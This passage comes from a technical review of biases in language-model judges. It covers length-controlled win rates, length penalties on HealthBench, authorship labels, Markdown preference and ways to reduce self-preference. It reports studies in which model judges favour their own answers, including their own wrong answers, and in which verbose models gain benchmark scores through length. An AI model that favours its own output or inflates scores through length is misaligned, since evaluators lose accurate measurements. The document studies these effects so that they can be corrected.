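They also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the win rates on two groups of instructions, those where the system's response is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw rate divided by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity is the normalized standard deviation across the verbosity prompts, and the gain from truncation is in percentage points.

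| Score | Gain from truncation | Sensitivity to verbosity | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Length balancing is the easiest to exploit because a few good responses can fill one of the two groups and decide half of the score. Length normalization resists truncation best and takes only a line of code, but its result is no longer a true win rate because the scores of two systems against each other need not add up to 100%.

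### Systems that never write short texts

The regression can only estimate how length affects a system's results if the system's responses vary in length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there are no verdicts on responses shorter than the baseline's, and the score at equal length is an extrapolation.

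When every response is about two units longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δlen/s) is close to 0.96 for all of them, so the length term is nearly constant and the regression cannot separate it from the model term. In the earlier example, the regression would find a total of about 0.97 but could not determine whether the model term was 0.2 or 0.97, so the length-controlled rate could be anywhere from 55% to 73%. The regularization that protects against truncation pushes the rate towards 73%, which favours the verbose system.

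D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened to one of their models. They trained several versions of Llama 3 8B and tested them on AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Version | Added length (characters) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MixEval-Hard, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a stronger model's responses | +1,883 | +6.99 | +2.45 |
| Learns from small revisions of its own responses | +520 | +5.08 | +7.65 |

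The verbose version gained more on AlpacaEval but much less on MixEval-Hard. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so this comparison is only suggestive. When a model's response lengths don't overlap with the baseline's, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting it for shorter or longer responses until they do. A histogram of Δlen for each system is enough to show whether this is necessary.

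### Length-adjusted rubric scores in 2026

Judges still tend to rate longer answers higher in recent evaluations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for the answer's position and the model that wrote it. On one dataset, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 higher on the rubric. In six-turn conversations from a second dataset, they ranked 3 places better. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this may not all be bias. The link between length and self-preference was inconsistent, as models favoured their own longer-than-usual answers less on the first dataset and more on the second.

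Rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that the judge checks, create their own advantage for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. For this reason OpenAI adjusts its scores on HealthBench, a family of health benchmarks graded with rubrics. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Korean company NAVER, gives the adjustment as a formula:

adjusted score = s − c·(ℓ − 2000)

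where s is the rubric score of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is its length in characters and c is the penalty per character. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the penalties per 500 characters on a 100-point scale: 2.99 points for the main benchmark, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. OpenAI does not tell the models about the penalty in their prompts.

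Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. The HealthBench rows below are OpenAI's results, and the HealthBench Hard rows come from the KMed team's runs, with lengths inferred from the scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | HealthBench | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| KMed-31B | HealthBench Hard | about 4,100 | 41.9 | 25.3 |
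| GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench Hard | about 1,700 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | HealthBench Hard | about 2,800 | 38.3 | 32.0 |

KMed-31B has the best raw score of the three models on HealthBench Hard and the worst length-adjusted score. Its training raised the raw score by 19 points over the model it started from, but the adjusted score by only 7. OpenAI (2026) used the same adjustment in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. That model led GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional by about 4 points with or without the adjustment, because their answers were almost equally long.

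AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each system, while HealthBench applies one penalty to all of them. According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the HealthBench Professional procedure estimates how scores change with length across different levels of verbosity. Deliberately varying verbosity produces the short and long answers that positivity requires. However, using one penalty assumes that 500 extra characters affect the score equally for every system and at every length.

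Data from *MDIA* (2026), a medical system made of several cooperating models, cast doubt on that assumption. Its answers on HealthBench Professional had an average rubric score of 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. Very short answers left out required content, and length beyond 3,000 characters added little to the score. MDIA's developers then instructed it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Under OpenAI's length penalty, that cut alone would add 4.7 points to the adjusted score if the rubric score stayed the same.

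Other evaluations choose a different reference length. The clinical reasoning benchmark uses the median length of the models' default answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardized cases, and gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short. *NoeVera* (2026), which evaluates a research system, fits each system's rubric scores to the logarithm of response length and compares the systems at 1,240 words. The adjustment moved its scores by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed no ranking. Most of these evaluations report both adjusted and unadjusted scores, so readers can see how much a result depends on length.

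### Length control on human and machine text

All the tests so far compared machine text with machine text. When one of the texts is human-written, length control reduces the preference for machine text only to the extent that the machine text is longer and the judge rewards length. The résumé study controlled for length, yet the larger models still strongly preferred polished summaries with the same facts.

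If the machine texts win despite being shorter, as in LLM-REVAL, length control widens the gap. Suppose a judge picks the machine text in 70% of pairs, the machine texts are one unit shorter than the human ones, and φ is 0.8 as before. The length term is then −0.61. Setting it to zero raises the machine texts' win rate to 81%, because it removes the disadvantage that the regression attributes to their shorter length.

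Positivity is also harder to satisfy. The machine-written abstracts in Laurito's experiment were so much longer than the human ones that few pairs would be close to equal length. Longer versions of old human texts aren't available, but evaluators can regenerate the machine texts with a word limit. If that is impossible, they should use only pairs whose lengths overlap. Estimating φ from pairs of machine texts and applying it to human ones is risky, because extra length may be information in a human text but padding in a machine one.

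### Why the regression cannot correct for authorship

Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can handle other biases if each becomes an additional feature. This works for something like bulleted lists, because the same system uses them in some responses and not in others. It is tempting to treat machine authorship the same way, with a term α that applies whenever a machine text faces a human one:

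log[P(machine wins) / P(human wins)] = (θ_m − θ_b) + α + φ·tanh(Δlen/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

The baseline b is now a human writer. θ_m − θ_b is meant to be the difference in quality, and α the judge's preference for machine-written text. Every text by system m is machine-written, so α is the same in all of its comparisons, and the data determine only the sum of α and the quality difference. If the machine wins 70% of pairs at equal length and the instruction term is zero, the sum is 0.85. Each row below fits those verdicts equally well.

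| Machine-text preference α | Quality difference | Win rate after removing α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.50 | −0.65 | 34% |

The machine text could be better than the human text, equal to it or worse. Comparing more pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help separate its parts.

Regression software may still print an estimate, because regularization selects one of the possible answers. If the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients and the human baseline is fixed at zero, minimizing the penalty splits a single machine system's log-odds of 0.85 evenly between α and quality, which gives a corrected win rate of 60%. With nine such systems, each winning 70% of its pairs, it assigns nine tenths of the 0.85 to α, and every system's corrected rate is 52%. The judge behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely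 from the number of systems.

Adding human writers gives a better estimate of the average difference between people and models, but that difference still combines quality with the judge's preference. Treating all of it as preference means assuming that people and models write equally well on average.

Adding judges can reveal self-preference, but it can't show whether a preference they all share reflects quality. In a small comparison by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked the same five models in the same order, but a shared preference for machine text could produce the same agreement.

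Separating the two takes human ratings of both texts, as in the regression of Spiliopoulou and colleagues. For pairwise comparisons with length control, it becomes

log[P(machine wins) / P(human wins)] = β·Δh + α + φ·tanh(Δlen/s)

where Δh is the human rating of the machine text minus that of the human text, and β is how closely the judge follows the ratings. Δh varies from pair to pair even within one system, so the regression can now estimate α. It is the judge's remaining preference when people rate the two texts equally and their lengths match.

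## Removing signs of authorship: labels, formatting and wording

Another way to reduce a judge's preference for machine-written text is to remove signs of who wrote each text. These signs include labels such as names and filenames, formatting such as headings and bullet points, and the wording itself. It makes sense to remove them in that order, because deleting a label leaves the text intact, while reformatting changes how it reads and rewording can change what it means.

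### Labels

A label is any information outside the text that suggests who wrote it. In 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale tested the effect of labels in a study described in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model) wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccination mandates and climate policy. The same models then rated how much they agreed with the statements. Some prompts named no source, and others attributed the statement to a person of a certain nationality or to another language model.

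Across 192,000 ratings, the four models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time when the prompt named no source. Most of them agreed slightly less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to another AI, and much less when the prompt named "a person from China" as the author. These ratings measure agreement with an argument, so they don't show directly how a label would affect a grade for writing.

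In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how authorship labels affect quality scores. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the judges never saw a model's own prose. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt described each selection as either the judge's own or the work of "another language model", and the description was false half the time.

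Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). Compared with unlabelled selections, eight of the ten judges gave significantly higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and eight gave significantly lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 machine-written research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

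Even a filename can act as a label. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three judges to grade the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. The author had written all four without AI help. Only the filename changed, between "Document.md" and versions such as "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge graded every combination of document and filename 152 times. Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by models from the same three developers as the judges. The table gives the average effects in points.

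| Judge | AI label on human texts | AI label on machine texts | Judge's own label on human texts | Judge's own label on its own family's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.10 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.16 |

The first two columns compare AI labels with a human name. For the human texts, the baseline combines the human name and the unlabelled file. The last two columns compare the label of the judge's own family with its rivals' labels. Five of the six AI-label effects are negative, which fits the Zurich result, but all six are small.

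Labels had much larger effects on single documents than on the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under a Claude label than under a rival's label, but scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher. Changing the filename of one document moved this judge's average score for it by up to 0.85 points, about 44% of the gap between the judge's highest-rated and lowest-rated documents. In the experiment with machine-written texts, label effects that were the same for every text explained about 63% of the label-related variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the rest depending on the text.

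Subtracting an average label effect from the scores would therefore not correct them. Removing the label is more effective and takes little effort. Every file should have the same neutral name, and a script should delete author names, affiliations, model names and document properties. The judge's prompt needs checking too, since a phrase such as "your previous answer" labels the text as the judge's own. Some labels are in the text itself, for example when a chatbot mentions in its reply that it is an AI.

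A practical weakness of Popov's experiment is that it put filenames in the prompt, because the service that connected to the models dropped the names of uploaded files. In a small check with a Claude judge and one document, a Claude label raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the file was uploaded. The software around the model also differed between these runs. Evaluators should therefore test labels in the setup that will produce the real scores. The University of Zurich recommends running the same questions with and without a source, and a few dozen texts are enough to find a large effect.

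### Distrust of AI labels and preference for machine text

Judges mark text down when it is labelled as AI-written, yet prefer machine text when there is no label. These findings can both be true because the experiments change different things. Adding a label changes what the judge is told about the author while the words stay the same. In a blind comparison, the judge has only the words, and it can favour familiar or polished wording without identifying the author as a machine.

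Removing authorship labels can increase a judge's preference for machine text. Suppose a human text and a machine text both deserve a 6, and the judge adds 0.5 points for machine-like wording and subtracts 0.3 for an AI label. With correct labels, the machine text gets 6.2 and the human text gets 6.0. Without labels, the machine text gets 6.5 and the human text still gets 6.0. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5 points because the label penalty no longer offsets part of the preference for machine-like wording.

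Keeping the labels to offset the preference would still be a mistake. The penalty for an AI label differs between judges and documents, so it would cancel the preference only by chance. It would also lower the score of any human text wrongly labeled as AI-written, to 5.7 in this example. Evaluators who remove labels should expect the measured preference to rise in some cases, and should measure it again before judging the next remedy.

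Popov's second experiment also shows that judges can still score their own family's texts differently after the labels are removed. With a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from the judge's general leniency and the writer's general appeal. Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. These differences are larger than the average label effects on the same texts.

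By contrast, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their blind test after controlling for the quality of the selections and the judges' severity. The estimate was 0.003 points on the 7-point scale, excluding two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. The selections were still identifiable, as a simple classifier could match a selection to its model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Comparing the two studies suggests that the bias in Popov's test comes from the way models write, though the judges and tasks also differed.

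### Formatting

Chatbots often answer in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, bold type and lists with symbols such as # and *. Human essays and articles written before chatbots rarely use it, so a judge that scores Markdown more highly will tend to favour the machine text.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured judges' preference for Markdown while comparing nine ways to reduce their biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each once in Markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked Markdown minus the share in which it picked prose, so it runs from −1 to 1.

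| Judge | Bias score, all topics | Factual questions | Creative writing | Markdown picks, 30-pair check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Human annotators | | | | 57% |

If the judge declared no ties, a score of 0.76 means it picked Markdown in 88% of comparisons. The order of the two texts had almost no effect in the same study, with bias scores of at most 0.04 when the texts were identical. The preference for Markdown was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference and GPT-4o picked prose more often.

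Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read, so part of the preference could be justified. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs, shown in random order, and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose Markdown in 63% of cases and the other in 50%, an average of 57%. Four of the five judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of cases. Llama had the 73% rate, but it chose prose in only 3% of cases and declared a tie in the rest, so its preference for Markdown over prose is stronger than that rate alone shows.

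This is a weak check. Two people made 60 choices in total, for a margin of error of about 13 points, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. One of them had designed the study, and annotators can't be blinded to headings and bullets. A third volunteer chose the first text every time, so Soumik excluded those answers. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap for the two Gemini judges, but a larger group of independent raters could easily move the human figure by several points. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and every text in the test was machine-written.

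#### Converting texts to one format

Soumik recommends converting all texts to the same format before judging them, but did not test how well this works. For most prose, a script can convert the text by deleting heading markers, bold and italic markers, bullets, emoji and repeated blank lines. The same script should process the human texts, because they may also contain signs of their origin, such as curly quotation marks, page numbers or the line breaks of a scanned document.

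The script leaves every word in place, so some traces of the old format remain. A bulleted list without its bullets is still a series of short fragments, and a former heading becomes an odd line of two or three words. Asking the writing model for plain paragraphs from the start avoids the problem. If the evaluation has to use existing texts, a model can turn the lists into sentences, although this is a form of rewording. Tables and code should keep their layout, since they are hard to understand without it.

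An evaluator can also measure the effect of formatting by having the judge compare each human text with the machine text twice, once with the machine text's original formatting and once with that formatting removed. If the judge picks the machine text in 70% of pairs when it is formatted and 58% when it is plain, formatting accounts for 12 percentage points. Human ratings of both versions would show how much of that difference reflects better readability.

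#### Style control

When text can't be reformatted, a ranking can correct for formatting statistically. Chatbot Arena has done this since August 2024 with a method called style control, which adds style features to the regression that turns votes into a ranking, much as AlpacaEval adds a length term. The method was published in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), and the current version of that post is *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang.

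The features are the number of tokens, headings, bold elements and lists in each response. For length, the feature is the difference between the two responses divided by their sum:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the total length. A 20-token gap is 0.02 on this measure for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens.

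With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than the formatting features. The votes came from people, so the small effect of formatting fits the small human preference for Markdown in Soumik's check. Formatting could have a much larger weight in a ranking based on a model judge's verdicts, so the evaluator has to estimate that weight from those verdicts.

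LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to control for the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the response. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. LMArena, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two corrections in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. One adjusts for an advantage of the model on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

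Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis is observational, so the regression may treat some of a response's quality as style. For example, a response that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The regression also cannot separate the effect of formatting from that of authorship if nearly all the machine texts use Markdown and none of the human texts do. Style control is therefore better suited to ranking models against each other. Converting all the texts to the same format avoids this problem when comparing human and machine text.

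### Replacing a few words

A judge can still respond to a text's wording after the labels and formatting are removed. The most detailed test of changing the wording is in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026). They start from the idea that a judge favours its own text partly because it can recognize that text as its own. If so, small changes that make the text harder to recognize should reduce the preference.

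They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words, with correct answers determined by people.

1. Each model read a passage and a question, chose one of four options and gave a short reason.
2. A judge received the passage, the question and two models' answers, one of which was often its own, and had to pick the correct one.
3. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng dropped the pair if its choice changed.
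4. They also dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so every remaining verdict was either correct or incorrect.

The five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng call self-preference harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy dropped more when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself better than the other models in 73% of comparisons, but it was better in 66% according to the answer key.

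In a separate prompt, each judge had to identify which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between identifying an answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.65). This doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because whatever makes an answer convincing to a judge may also lead the judge to identify it as its own, which would produce the same correlation.

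To test for a cause, Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their answers less often and more often picked the competing model's correct answer. The figures for four additional judges show the size of the effect. The recognition rates cover all cases, while the other figures cover only cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

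| Judge | Picks correct answer: original | After two synonyms | Recognizes own answer: original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Some of those errors are ordinary mistakes, since Roytburg and colleagues' control showed that a judge that misunderstands a question may accept a wrong answer from anyone. These mistakes don't affect the improvement, because the questions were the same before and after the replacement. Mistral Small fits the explanation poorly, because it improved the most despite hardly recognizing its own answers to begin with.

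A worse-written answer would also lose votes, so Mahbub and Feng had to rule out that the synonyms had damaged the text. They gave the same original and altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less than judges evaluating their own answers. Thirty annotators also compared the original and altered versions of 500 answers, with five people for each, and showed no significant preference. Together, these results make a loss of quality an unlikely explanation.

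The same replacement also affects cases where the judge's own answer is right. Over both kinds of cases, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell for the other three, with the largest drop (2.8%) for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest judges in the study.

Mahbub and Feng found a similar pattern in code. A separate model rewrote Python solutions in a different style, and tests confirmed that their output stayed the same. After this rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55% when it compared its own faulty solution with a correct one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, though these percentages come from small samples. Llama 3.1 70B did not improve against three of the six other models.

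To use this method, an evaluator has to know which answer the judge wrote, because only that answer is altered. Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both texts. An evaluator who knows which answer is the judge's could more easily use a judge that wrote neither text. The experiment also compared only machine texts. Third-party judges reacted only slightly to the changes, which gives little reason to expect that replacing two words with synonyms would weaken a general preference for machine text.

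### Paraphrase and shared beliefs

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers looked like the judge's own writing. Although changing two words helps, this increased both recognition and harmful self-preference.

They attribute this to shared belief. When both answers have the same style, the judge can still tell them apart by their claims, and it chooses the one it agrees with. On a multiple-choice question, this is usually the option it chose before. The judge's own paraphrase may also have made the competitor's answer less clear. The experiment does not rule this out, because its quality checks covered only the synonym replacements.

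Another test paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge, so the judge had to choose between its own answer and its own wording. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct option, which suggests that they still favoured their own wording even when it supported a claim they had rejected. The two smaller judges became less accurate. Quality may explain part of the result, because a larger model can write a more convincing reason for either option.

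Shared belief probably matters less where there is no right answer. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, each model had recognizable preferences in story elements, but the judges did not favour selections that matched their own. A judge assessing answers to a factual question has a stronger reason to prefer the one it already believes.

Rewording is therefore most useful for comparing human and machine text when both state the same facts. If their claims differ, removing differences in style leaves the judge to decide on content alone. An evaluator wants this when the judge is accurate, but a judge that is wrong about the content will favour the text that repeats its mistake. That text is more likely to be machine-written, because models often share the same errors.

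### Rewriting both texts with a third model

A more thorough version of this remedy is to have both texts rewritten in the same style by a model that wrote neither. Chae and colleagues did this with their 90 research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not among the judges. However, all the proposals were machine-written, and the researchers did not compare the rewritten versions' scores with scores for the originals, so their data don't show how much the rewriting helped.

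Experiments in which a model rewrites only the human text have had mixed results. Polishing raised the human papers' scores in LLM-REVAL, but rewriting did not raise the passages' relevance grades in the search study by Balog and colleagues. The benefit seems to depend on how much the task lets wording affect the verdict.

An evaluator can test the remedy on a sample of matched pairs with four comparisons:

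| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original human text and original machine text | The preference before rewriting |
| Rewritten human text and rewritten machine text | The preference after rewriting |
| Original human text and its own rewrite | The judge's preference for the rewriter's wording over the human's |
| Original machine text and its own rewrite | The effect of rewriting on text that was already machine-written |

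Human raters should judge the same comparisons, because the rewrite may change the quality of either text. If the quality-adjusted gap falls from 30 points to 5 and the judge still agrees with the raters about which text is better, wording explains most of the preference. If the gap stays near 30, content is the more likely cause, and further rewording will not remove it.

The gap can also shrink because rewriting makes the two texts too similar for the judge to tell which is better. Rewriting improves clumsy prose and flattens good prose, so the judge may start to guess, and more verdicts would then change with the order of the texts. Evaluators can test for this by including pairs of human texts that clearly differ in quality and checking whether the judge still picks the better one after both have been rewritten.

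Changes in meaning are harder to detect. A rewriting model may drop a qualification, replace a technical term with a near-synonym or correct a mistake that should have lowered the writer's score. Comparing lists of the facts in the original and the rewrite catches some of these errors, but people should also read a sample. The rewriting model should not be one of the models under test, because it would probably leave its own text almost unchanged while heavily altering the human text.

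Even after a faithful rewrite, the judge is grading machine text instead of what the person wrote, and a good metaphor, a distinctive voice or an unusually clear explanation may be lost. This loss is acceptable when only the content counts, as in checking whether a document answers a query or comparing research ideas. With essays, fiction or application letters, the judge also has to assess the writing, so an evaluator can safely remove the labels and make the formatting uniform but has to leave the wording alone. The evaluator then has to reduce the remaining preference by changing the judge or adjusting its scores.

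## Instructions and rubrics for the judge

Changing the judge's prompt takes almost no effort and doesn't alter the texts, so it suits essays, applications and other work where the wording matters. The new prompt can tell the judge to ignore who wrote a text, or it can replace a general question about quality with narrower ones.

### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

In their résumé study, Xu and colleagues tried the simplest instruction. They told the judge in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each task, not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote the résumés. They added, "Focus only on the quality of the content." Three judges then compared their own summaries with the human ones again. The table gives the adjusted gap in points and the equivalent share of evenly matched pairs in which the judge picks its own text.

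| Judge | Gap before | Gap after | Own text picked before | Own text picked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 91.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 89.5% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The gap shrank for all three judges, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still picked their own text in about four pairs out of five.

Xu and colleagues do not explain why the effect varies so much. They chose the instruction because they suspect judges recognize their own style and favour it. If so, the instruction can remove only the part of the preference that depends on a guess about the author. A judge that picks a summary because it sounds fluent and professional can follow the instruction and still pick it. Llama's preference may have depended more on guessing the author, but the experiment did not measure how often the judges recognized their own text.

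Telling a judge to focus on content should weaken a preference for wording but not a preference for extra information. This could be another reason the instruction affected Llama more than GPT-4o. In the test with polished summaries, which kept the facts the same, GPT-4o's gap shrank much more than Llama's, so Llama's preference seems to depend more on wording. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit this pattern. Its gap also stayed large in that test, but the instruction reduced it by only 12 points, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3 follows such instructions less well.

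The instruction could also narrow the gap for a bad reason, since mentioning AI may prompt a judge to look for machine writing and mark it down, as some judges did when they saw an AI label. The main results include no confidence intervals for the instruction's effect and do not show whether it made the judges agree with human raters more often. Each judge also compared only its own text with human text, so the narrower gap could reflect a weaker preference for its own text, for machine text in general, or for both.

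An evaluator can test most of this by running three prompts on one set of matched pairs: the original prompt, one with the full instruction, and one that asks the judge only to focus on content. The set should include machine texts by several models. It should also include some pairs in which human raters clearly prefer the machine text, because a judge that starts rejecting those texts has overcorrected.

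### Splitting the verdict into criteria

Rubric decomposition replaces the overall judgement with several smaller ones.

1. The evaluator writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight before seeing any texts.
2. The judge assesses each text on each criterion, with a score or a yes or no.
3. A script combines the results by a fixed rule, and the judge has no further say.

The most common rule is a weighted sum:

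total = Σ w_k · s_k

where s_k is the text's score on criterion k and w_k is the weight. HealthBench grades answers this way, and some developers also use such totals as rewards in training.

Many prompts contain a rubric but omit the third step. The judge scores the criteria and then names the better text, and nothing ties its choice to its scores. The difference matters in a case like this invented one, with scores from 1 to 5:

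| Criterion | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 19 |

The human text wins by two points if the criteria are weighted equally, and by three to one with one tie if each criterion counts as one vote. A judge whose verdict isn't calculated from the scores can report these same scores and still choose the machine text because it reads more smoothly.

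A fixed rule keeps the preference out of the final step, but the preference can still affect the scores. If the judge adds b_k points to every machine text on criterion k, each machine text's total rises by Σ w_k · b_k. In the example, one extra point each for completeness, clarity and reasoning would bring the machine text to 22 and reverse the result. The vote would end in a two-to-two tie, because a vote ignores the size of each difference.

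Decomposition still helps because it shows which criteria introduce the preference. Human raters can score a sample of texts on the same criteria, and the evaluator can then estimate the bias b_k for each criterion and drop the most biased criteria or give them less weight. Yes-or-no criteria reduce the effect of bias further, because a small bias changes the verdict only for texts near the boundary between yes and no.

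### Five dimensions in one prompt

Yang and colleagues tested a related method on four judges with high self-preference, using the equal-quality pairs of machine texts from their earlier measurements. They prompted the judge to say which of two responses was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then to make a final choice. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a single overall impression more easily than five specific comparisons.

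Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on whether the 31.5% is the average of the four reductions or the reduction in the average bias. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing did not have the same effect and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

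The paper describes the final choice as a majority vote over the five dimensions. Under the published prompt, however, the judge decides "based on overall quality" and outputs a single letter, so its choices on the five dimensions are never recorded and can't be counted. The text also describes the baseline as separate scores from 0 to 10, but the baseline figures are those of the ordinary pairwise prompt. The result is therefore evidence for listing criteria and then letting the judge decide freely, but it does not show how well a majority vote would work.

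Indecision could also explain some of the improvement. If a judge makes the same choice in both orders in a share c of pairs, and picks its own text in a share s of those, the measure of self-preference works out to

c · (s − ½)

assuming that the judge is equally consistent with its own texts and other models' texts. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, c is 87% and s is 85%. A prompt that makes a judge change its mind more often lowers c, and the measured bias falls even if s stays the same. LongCat-Flash-Chat's consistency would have to drop to 26% to explain its whole improvement, which seems unlikely. For the other three judges, losing between one in ten and one in five of their consistent verdicts would be enough. Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still identify the better text when the difference was large, but this does not rule out more indecision on close pairs.

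### The nine-strategy comparison

The broadest test of judging prompts is Soumik's comparison of nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The main results cover four changes to the plain prompt:

- The rubric prompt has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5.
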